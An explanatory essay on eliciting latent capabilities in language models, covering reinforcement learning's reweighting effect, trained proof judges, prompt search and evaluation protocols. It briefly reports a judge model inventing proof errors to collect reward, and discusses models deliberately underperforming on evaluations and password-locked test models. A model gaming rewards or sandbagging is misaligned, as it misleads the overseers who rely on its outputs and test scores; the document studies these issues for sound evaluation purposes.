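In 2025, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reported that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters take up only 400 bytes, about as much as a few lines of text. That leaves little room for new knowledge, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its other weights.

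Counting parameters is a crude measure, because a parameter can hold a lot of useful information or almost none. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure the information directly in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They start with how improbable each correct answer is under the model, measured in bits. An answer that the model gives a probability of one half counts as one bit, and an answer with a probability close to one counts as almost zero.

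To calculate excess description length (EDL), researchers go through the training examples in order and record the model's surprise at each answer just before training on it. They add these up, then subtract the surprise they would expect from the finished model on the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here n is the number of training examples, and θᵢ₋₁ is the model's weights just before training on example i. The loss ℓ is the model's surprise at the correct answer yᵢ to the question xᵢ, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average surprise on new examples. EDL estimates how much information the model has absorbed that helps it with new examples. Memorising random answers gives an EDL near zero because it doesn't help with new examples.

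Suppose two judges both start by guessing, with an average surprise of one bit per verdict. After training on 1,000 graded proofs, both average 0.2 bits, equivalent to always giving the right verdict a probability of 87%. The first judge reaches this level after ten proofs, so its EDL is 10 × 0.8 = 8 bits. The second improves steadily throughout, so its average excess is 0.4 bits and its EDL is 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 bits. The two judges have the same score as each other both before and after training, but the first probably had most of the ability before training.

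*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, reports this pattern in real models on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Bringing out an ability a model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

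The measure depends on the training method, so an inefficient method could make an ability the model already had look newly taught. The measure could also mislead when applied to proof judges, because making a lenient judge stricter may take very little information. A gain in accuracy that takes little information could therefore come from a better acceptance threshold rather than a hidden ability to find errors.

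### How training can make a rare behaviour common

A large gain can come from training that adds nothing new. Li and Liu show this for a common kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal outcome of such training is:

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In this formula, p₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, and q(y|x) is the probability after training. R is the reward for that response, and β is the strength of the penalty. Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward.

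Suppose a judge finds the error in a certain proof in 1% of its runs. Finding it earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and β is 0.2. The factor for a successful response is exp(1 / 0.2) = exp(5), or about 148, and for every other response it is 1. The new probability of success is therefore

(0.01 × 148) / (0.01 × 148 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.60

The judge now finds the error in 60% of its runs. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points and for a slightly stronger penalty:

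| Success before training | After, with β = 0.25 | After, with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 94% |
| 1% | 36% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 13% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained judge gives only responses that the original could have given, even though a rise from 1% to 60% looks like learning. Training has only made some of those responses more common, within what Li and Liu call the model's accessible support. The change can also seem sudden. In the second row, a small reduction in the penalty makes the rare behaviour the usual one.

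Real training may fall short of this ideal because it can reward only successes that occur. If a model makes ten attempts at a problem and succeeds 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance that all ten fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that in a widely used method the model then learns nothing from that problem, because the method compares the attempts with each other and they all earned the same reward.

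Training on written examples avoids this problem, since an example can contain a solution that the model would practically never produce on its own. Training on such a solution does more than reweight existing behaviour. For this reason Li and Liu reject the common view that training on examples only elicits abilities while reinforcement learning creates them. Either method can elicit or create abilities, depending on where the good responses come from.

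### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Researchers disagree about how much of the progress in mathematical reasoning comes from this kind of reweighting. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of a given number of attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems when both versions had 128 attempts.

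They conclude that the training made models better at producing solutions they could already find, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all. Because a model with many attempts may guess the right number, they read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school word problems. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had a valid argument. They found the same effects of training in coding, where a program has to pass a series of tests and a guess seldom will.

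The main reply is that improving simple skills can make previously impossible problems solvable. Wang and colleagues, who pointed out that a model can manage every step of a solution and still almost never complete it, tested this with four invented algebraic systems. They trained models only on single-step problems and tested them on problems with two to five steps. After training, models solved at a useful rate some problems that they had previously failed in all 128 attempts. The success rate on a whole problem closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps (correlations between 0.69 and 0.96). Training also made some problems harder for the models, which supports part of what Yue and colleagues found.

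Models can also learn to combine skills by practising combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of linked problems and testing them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models trained on a number puzzle also solved puzzles whose solutions had structures absent from their training.

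But reinforcement learning may not help a model that has only the separate skills. In an experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on three- to five-part problems greatly improved a model that had already seen some worked two-part problems. It did not improve a model that could do each part but had never seen an example of combining them.

Cai and colleagues report the largest gain in range. Averaged over five models, their method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. However, in each of three rounds, their method also used a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or beyond the limit of what the model could solve. The result therefore supports Yue and colleagues on ordinary reinforcement learning and fits their finding that imitating a stronger model can extend a weaker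 one's range. It also suggests that very few outside examples may be needed.

These findings don't show how much of the gain from training could have come from prompting instead. The closest evidence is in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which studied a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. The study had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained version's token wherever the two versions' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

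Every one of these mixed solutions opened with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Making the original model start with that word was enough to raise its score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. A user could do this without training the model. The rest of the gain came from choices in the middle of the reasoning, and the researchers found no simple rule that reproduced them. Inserting words such as "Wait" at fixed points didn't work, and making the original model use its own most probable token at the points of disagreement raised the score only to 14.7%.

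The original model generated 96% of the tokens, but that doesn't mean it had 96% of the ability. The procedure used the trained model at every step, and a single word from it could change everything that followed. Still, the experiment suggests that an instruction given at the start can replace some of what training does, and that much of the rest depends on decisions that nobody has yet found a way to prompt for.

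Ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to make existing solutions more likely, and under some conditions it also brings longer chains of reasoning within reach. Whether those chains count as a new ability depends on the definition. If the definition sets a budget, they can count as one even if the model could already do every step. A user who makes only one attempt benefits either way, because training has made a latent ability more dependable.

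### What training does for proof judges

The arguments in this dispute rely on counting successes over many attempts, which doesn't work for yes-or-no verdicts. Evidence about trained judges comes mainly from their accuracy on new proofs.

Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,733 graded proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human grader's. Its accuracy on 292 other proofs from the corpus rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, slightly higher than the much larger Qwen3-235B's. But on 560 proofs of undergraduate competition problems, a kind almost absent from its training, accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 75.0%.

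Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, tried to make training more general by using more varied proofs. They had several models write new proofs, rephrase existing ones, and fill in steps the researchers had removed. Three models then gave each proof a total of five verdicts, and the researchers kept it only if all five agreed. People checked samples from each batch and discarded batches with unreliable verdicts. This produced most of a training set of 20,904 proofs with less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours or more for grading every proof by hand.

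As in the earlier study, the reward depended on whether the judge's verdict was correct. A judge that guesses is right about half the time, so training can strengthen careless or garbled reasoning that happens to reach the correct verdict. Yang and colleagues had another model check responses for repetition and unsupported conclusions, and gave no reward to those that contained them.

They also tested the judge that Dekoninck and colleagues had trained. The two 8-billion-parameter judges started from the same model, so their results are easy to compare:

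| Judge | Test proofs | Accuracy before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues, 8B | Open Proof Corpus | 70.7% | 83.8% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues, 8B | Yang and colleagues' test set | 71.6% | 64.6% |
| ProofVerifier, 8B | Open Proof Corpus | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| ProofVerifier, 8B | Yang and colleagues' test set | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| ProofVerifier, 8B | ProofBench | 59.3% | 67.5% |
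| ProofVerifier, 32B | Open Proof Corpus | 70.2% | 81.3% |
| ProofVerifier, 32B | Yang and colleagues' test set | 72.5% | 82.4% |
| ProofVerifier, 32B | ProofBench | 56.9% | 69.4% |

The judge trained on the Open Proof Corpus did worse on the new test set than it had before training. It may simply have become stricter, which would raise its score on the corpus test, where 64% of the proofs were flawed, and lower it on the new one, where 59% were correct. Mahdavi and colleagues found a similar shift toward strictness in the judge they trained on the same corpus. The first judge may also have learned surface cues from the corpus that did not carry over to the new test set.

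The 1,733 human verdicts contain at most one bit each, or about 217 bytes in total. That is too little to teach a model much mathematics, which makes eliciting more plausible than teaching. But it is more than enough to set a new threshold, or to convey that proofs about triangles are usually wrong, so the amount of data doesn't settle whether training brought out hidden ability.

ProofVerifier's gains are better evidence of improved checking, because they appeared on all three collections. Yang and colleagues also report accuracy on each kind of error in their own test set, so the two error rates can be calculated. After training, the 8B judge accepted about 43% of flawed proofs, down from about 56%, while the share of correct proofs it rejected stayed at about 10%. It must have become better at separating correct proofs from flawed ones, at least in this collection of 238.

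### Training a judge to give the right reasons

A judge that is rewarded only for its verdict can reject a flawed proof because of an error that isn't there. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to prevent this. They first had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a judge to list the problems in a proof and predict its score, with a larger reward the closer the prediction was to the experts' score. They noticed that the judge could still earn the full reward by inventing problems, as long as it predicted the right score.

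So they also had experts rate the judge's explanations, and used these ratings to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, to assess whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented problem received little or no reward. The average rating of the judge's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in how accurately it predicted scores.

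A test that scored only verdicts would miss this improvement. But the meta-verifier assigned the ratings, and the judge had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the rise may partly reflect the meta-verifier's particular standards.

Shao and colleagues also compared a trained judge with a model that was only prompted to check proofs. When they asked a proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the trained judge could easily find flaws. They then trained the proof-writing model to assess its own work, rewarding it for reporting errors.

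The final model wrote, checked and revised many proofs of each problem, stopping early if one passed 64 separate checks. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. For each problem it fully solved, it produced a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on most of the others it correctly identified what was still wrong. But in the solving loop that Huang and Yang built from prompts alone, solutions to hard problems often passed five repeated checks and were still wrong. The two systems used different models and problems and very different amounts of computation, so training may not explain the whole difference. Still, we would expect such a difference if training had removed errors that the prompted checker kept repeating.

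### Training compared with better prompts

Dekoninck and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured the gains from training against the same model with an ordinary prompt. They didn't search for better prompts as Naik and colleagues did, so their results don't show how much training adds beyond the best available prompts. On ProofBench, the twelve-call ensemble added 9.7 points to Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy, and training added 12.5 points to the accuracy of the 32B ProofVerifier. The gains are similar, but the trained model started much lower, and the studies used different measures. A fair comparison would apply both methods to one model and test it on proofs that neither method had used.

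A trained judge is cheaper to run, since it gives its verdict in one call instead of twelve. The two approaches can also work together. Before training, a majority vote over five runs raised the accuracy of Dekoninck and colleagues' judge by only 0.6 points, to 71.3%. After training, the same vote raised it by 4.3 points, to 88.1%. The trained judge's remaining errors must have varied more from run to run.

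Prompting is still the only option for people who use a model through a company's service and can't change its weights. It is also easier for people who have the weights but not hundreds of graded proofs. They can try a prompt in minutes and drop it if it doesn't help. They may also be able to reuse the prompt on a new model, whereas training would have to be repeated. Naik and colleagues' ensemble worked without changes on models that hadn't been used to tune it.

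Someone with access to the weights can check whether a prompt search missed anything by fine-tuning the judge on a few examples. If this improves its explanations of errors in new proofs far beyond what the best prompt achieved, the ability was probably already there and the search was incomplete. A suitable prompt still might not exist, because some changes may be easy to make in the weights but very hard to describe in words. Only people who can fine-tune the model could use an ability of that sort.

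## What can be concluded from a model's behaviour under a default prompt?

Many people who want to know how good a model is have only its score under an ordinary prompt, with no prompt search or extra training. This score is reasonable evidence of what ordinary users will get from the model. It gives only a minimum for what a skilled user could get, and it is very weak evidence that the model can't do something, although people sometimes use it to conclude that.

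Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench rose from 75.5% with an ordinary prompt to 85.2% with the twelve-call ensemble. A user with a similar prompt and similar proofs can expect a score of about 75.5%, and a skilled user can do at least as well. But nobody could have told from that score how much higher it would go, or whether the model lacked the mathematics for the proofs it misjudged.

The minimum ability shown under a default prompt can be far below what a better procedure achieves. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Another project then gave the same model better scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work and supplies it with tools. The model exploited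 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each, and all of them with several.

A model's score under a default prompt may not be a minimum for what a skilled user can get from it. If the test proofs were in the model's training data, or if the model relies on surface cues that happen to work on one collection, a skilled user may get worse results on new proofs.

### What default scores are good for

Default scores take little work to produce, and other people can easily repeat them. They can also predict everyday results better than a score from a long prompt search, because many users write one plain request and never try another. But the test still has to resemble real use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends matching the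 prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty to real use as far as practical. For a proof judge, this would also mean using a realistic mix of correct and flawed proofs.

A default prompt also protects against choosing a prompt because it got lucky. Suppose an evaluator tries twelve prompts on 100 proofs, and each prompt has a true accuracy of exactly 80%. Chance typically moves each measured score by about four points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the twelve will score about 86.5% on average, so the evaluator will report a gain of 6.5 points that doesn't exist. With 1,000 proofs, the false gain would be about two points. (In practice it would usually be smaller, because different prompts tend to fail on some of the same proofs.)

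This protection works only if the evaluator picks the default in advance. There is no standard default prompt for proof checking, and the three general prompts that Naik and colleagues took from earlier benchmarks gave very different results. Someone could run all three and call whichever scored best the default. Naik and colleagues did choose the best of the three for each open model after seeing the results, but this raised the baseline and made the ensemble's gain look smaller.

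One prompt can suit some models better than others, so the guidance from the International Network separates how models produce answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should be the same for every model. Whether the prompts should also be the same depends on whether the test is about a particular prompt or about what each model can do.

### How evaluators look for more

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the institute's checklist for experiments that try to get better performance from a model. Researchers first set a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot study. They keep test data out of the material they use for tuning. They look for and fix glaring failures, make sure the model can use its tools, and try prompting techniques that might help,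 such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. They then report what failed as well as what worked.

Reporting failed prompts saves colleagues from repeating them and helps readers judge the result. A score from a prompt that beat two others is more convincing than the same score from a prompt that beat two hundred, because trying more prompts makes a high score by luck more likely.

The institute also uses these experiments to model people with different skills, subject knowledge and computing resources. What a skilled user could get from a model therefore varies from user to user. For example, a teacher might copy a published prompt, while a company could run twelve calls per proof or train its own judge.

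The International Network describes tuning and testing on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. It recommends dividing the data into three separate sets, a method it credits to the AISI protocol. Researchers use a handful of items for informal exploration, typically 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for one final evaluation. They shouldn't look at the evaluation set until they have finished tuning. The percentages are only a starting point, since the number of items in each set matters more.

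For proofs, how researchers divide the data also matters. IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 proofs but only 30 problems, and different attempts at a problem often share a mistake. If researchers split the collection by proof, a prompt tuned on one set can describe a mistake that also appears in the evaluation set, which raises the score. Splitting by problem keeps attempts at the same problem together, but leaves only six to nine problems in the evaluation set.

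METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems' ability to act on their own, pays more attention to why a model fails. Its guidelines tell evaluators to improve the model's performance on a set of development tasks and then measure it on separate test tasks. They read the failed attempts and sort the causes into three types. The examples in the last column are illustrations for a proof judge:

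| Type of failure | Meaning | What evaluators do on the test tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix works on nearly any task | Fix it and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success | The judge writes its verdict in a format the scoring program can't read |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | Leave it as a failure | The judge doesn't know when a theorem applies |
| Tradeoff | A fix is easy for these tasks but may do harm on others | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and leave what remains | The judge is too lenient |

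Evaluators stop working on the development tasks once they have fixed the spurious failures and addressed all other major causes of failure, or the top five if new ones keep appearing. If the model then does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, they may have fitted their methods too closely to the development tasks. METR also suggests trying the whole process on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability is known in advance.

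To account for what they may have missed, the evaluators state in their final report that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they added for future improvements is large enough. Ideally, another team then checks this by trying to get a higher score from the model.

Treating a proof judge's tradeoff between strictness and leniency as a spurious failure would not work. An evaluator has to know that a test proof is flawed to correct a lenient verdict on it, so doing so would count every missed error as a success. The evaluator has to set the right strictness on the development proofs and accept the errors that remain on the test. METR itself warns that evaluators can overestimate a model if they wrongly treat failures as spurious.

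These procedures are sensible, but there is little evidence yet about how well they work. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses, and it had not yet run a full evaluation by this method or checked experimentally that the types of failure behave as expected. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking for comments on its draft guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices in this area as only beginning to emerge.

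### When a failure is evidence of inability

To conclude that a model can't do something, an evaluator needs a reason to think that a better method wouldn't change the result. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, separates two such conclusions. One is that no user will be able to get a certain level of performance from the model. The other is that the model itself won't perform better in real use than it did in the test, even if real use brings out behaviour that the test did not.

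Evaluators can estimate what users will get from a model by comparing their own skill and time with the users'. If a testing team has more of both and still fails to bring out an ability, users will probably fail too. This holds only while conditions stay the same. Once someone publishes a better prompt or tool, every user can adopt it, so the evaluators need to repeat their tests. No team can anticipate everything the research community might later discover.

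The conclusion about the model is harder to support. Redwood Research considers whether prompting can be enough if the evaluator starts with a "helpful-only" model, one that developers have trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. The argument needs three claims:

1. The evaluator has an adequate list of the behaviours that could make the model do worse in the test than it is able to.
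2. The training for helpfulness has removed most of them. This is likely for behaviours that also appear on ordinary training tasks, where training can correct them.
3. The remaining behaviours are unlikely in this model.

A model might also underperform on purpose, and if it did so only on a few important tests, ordinary training might never correct it.

This argument doesn't work for the small proof judges that Naik and colleagues studied. The judges repeat faulty steps and fill gaps in proofs. Both habits lower their scores, and ordinary training clearly hadn't removed them. One likely reason is that training that rewards correct final answers seldom penalises a model for accepting someone else's bad proof. An evaluator who had only the default scores might not have put these habits on the list, since Naik and colleagues identified them by reading the judges' responses.

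The evidence that a model lacks an ability is stronger if both a broad prompt search and fine-tuning fail to bring it out. But Redwood Research points out that for fine-tuning to work, the training tasks have to bring out the same weakness as the test tasks, and the training has to penalise it. For example, training a judge only on short algebra proofs might not correct its habit of overlooking missing cases in combinatorics.

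Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They argue that current tests can't set any upper limit on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has brought out its full ability. Taken literally, this goes too far, since we can be confident that a model with a million parameters couldn't referee a research paper in number theory. But that confidence comes from what we know about small models in general, and one model's default score adds little to it.

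Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators worried about human misuse need to consider only the abilities that people can bring out, which is close to Redwood Research's conclusion about users. A thorough search can therefore set a rough, temporary upper limit on what current users will get from a model, even if it can't set one on what the weights can support.

### What published evaluations leave out

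A reader can't apply any of these distinctions without knowing which model a study tested and how. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined how often papers report this. It screened 112,303 records from 2022 to early 2026 and included 18,574 papers that tested language models, mainly on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract the details and compared its results with human coding of a small sample.

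One index combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. On this index, the best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the strongest model available at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on the same index. The gap between the tested models and the strongest available model grew by about four points a year.

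The size of the gap is uncertain, because most papers don't give the date of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap fell to 3.83 points if they assumed a year, and rose to 14.84 if they assumed no delay. For 746 papers that gave a date, the median was 3.52 points. That figure relies on better dates, but it may be too low for the other papers, because researchers who report the date may also choose their models more carefully.

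For models with a reasoning mode, only 111 of 524 full texts (21.2%) reported whether it was on. A score can be almost impossible to interpret without this information, because changing the reasoning effort alone moved gpt-oss-120b's AIME score by almost 40 points.

An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, rather than about the models tested. The problem applies to favourable conclusions as well as unfavourable ones. The audit found no clear difference in how far behind the tested models were between papers with negative conclusions and papers with positive ones. If outdated models were the main reason for unfavourable results, one might expect the papers with negative conclusions to have tested models that were further behind.

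Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments, and they say they can't tell whether newer models or better settings would have changed a paper's result. Their search also missed many papers, finding about 60% of the relevant ones in the two research topics where they checked. They could get a readable full text for only about a quarter of the papers they included, and those were not a random sample. They also recorded whether a paper described its prompting strategy but not whether the strategy was any good, so a paper could disclose everything on their list and still greatly underestimate its model.

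### What a fair comparison needs

Naik and colleagues reported their models and prompts in much more detail than most of those papers did. Their comparison is still hard to interpret because they used a tuned procedure for the small models but not the frontier models. A fair test of ability would treat both groups alike at each stage.

Each model should get its own prompt search, with the same search tool, tuning proofs and number of rounds, because a search may fit the prompts to the behaviour of the model it is run on. Researchers could then test both sets of prompts on both models to see how much of each gain came from this fitting.

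Equal computation can mean an equal number of calls, an equal number of tokens or an equal amount of money, and these measures can lead to very different comparisons. At Grayzel's prices, for example, one call to Claude Opus 4.7 costs as much as about a hundred calls to gpt-oss-120b. Someone comparing the models' abilities would want similar numbers of calls and tokens, while a buyer would care more about the price. Researchers can serve both by reporting scores at several budgets.

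Both models should judge the same held-out proofs, which the researchers use only after fixing every prompt and voting rule. The set has to be fairly large. With 250 proofs, half of them correct, a judge with a true balanced accuracy of 85% could easily score four points higher or lower by chance. Using the same proofs for both models removes some of this noise from the comparison, but a difference of two or three points may still be due to chance.

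The researchers should then report each model's score with the default prompt, with the best single prompt and with the whole procedure. These invented figures for balanced accuracy show why all three are useful:

| | Small model | Frontier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, one call | 75% | 87% | 12 points |
| Best single prompt, one call | 80% | 89% | 9 points |
| Whole procedure, twelve calls | 86% | 91% | 5 points |

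If a study reported only the small model's best result and the frontier model's default result, the two models would look almost equal, at 86% and 87%. When both models get equal treatment, the frontier model is ahead in every row, although better prompting more than halves the gap. If the frontier model had stayed at 87% in every row, the small model would have almost caught up.

The rows also show where each gain comes from. In this example, a better prompt gives the small model five points without any extra calls, and the rest of the procedure adds six. A user limited to one call per proof could still get almost half of the improvement.

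### A report on one proof judge

Qwen3.5-35B's results on ProofBench are a good case for such a report, because Naik and colleagues tuned the ensemble on a different model. The middle column gives what they reported:

| | What the study provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, one call | 75.5% balanced accuracy and 76.8% self-consistency with the best of three general prompts | A default prompt chosen before the results were known |
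| Best single prompt, one call | A control with one long prompt, which did about as well as an ordinary prompt | A search for the best single prompt |
| Whole procedure, twelve calls | 85.2% balanced accuracy and 92.0% self-consistency | A check of whether the judge identifies the real mistake |
| Prompt search | 30 rounds using gpt-oss-120b and 200 proofs, then a choice among the best ensembles using 400 more | A search using Qwen itself |
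| Frontier models | Three general prompts, with one call per verdict | The same kind of search, and twelve calls per verdict |

Naik and colleagues chose the final prompts and voting threshold using the 400 proofs they call a holdout set. Under the three-way division described above, those proofs would count as tuning data, and the final score would have to come from other proofs.

The report gives a fairly good idea of what users can expect on similar proofs, with or without the ensemble. ProofBench has only 435 proofs, so chance alone could move the 85.2% figure by three points or more in either direction. The gain of almost ten points is too large to be explained by chance variation of that size.

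The report doesn't settle how Qwen compares with the frontier models. With the ensemble, Qwen had a higher balanced accuracy on ProofBench than either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this comparison is unequal in the same way as 86% against 87% in the invented example. The report also doesn't establish what Qwen can't do, because the prompt search didn't use Qwen itself.

Running the finished ensemble may not require access to a frontier model, but the search that produced it relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write and revise the prompts. Nobody has yet shown that someone with only small models could find prompts that work as well.
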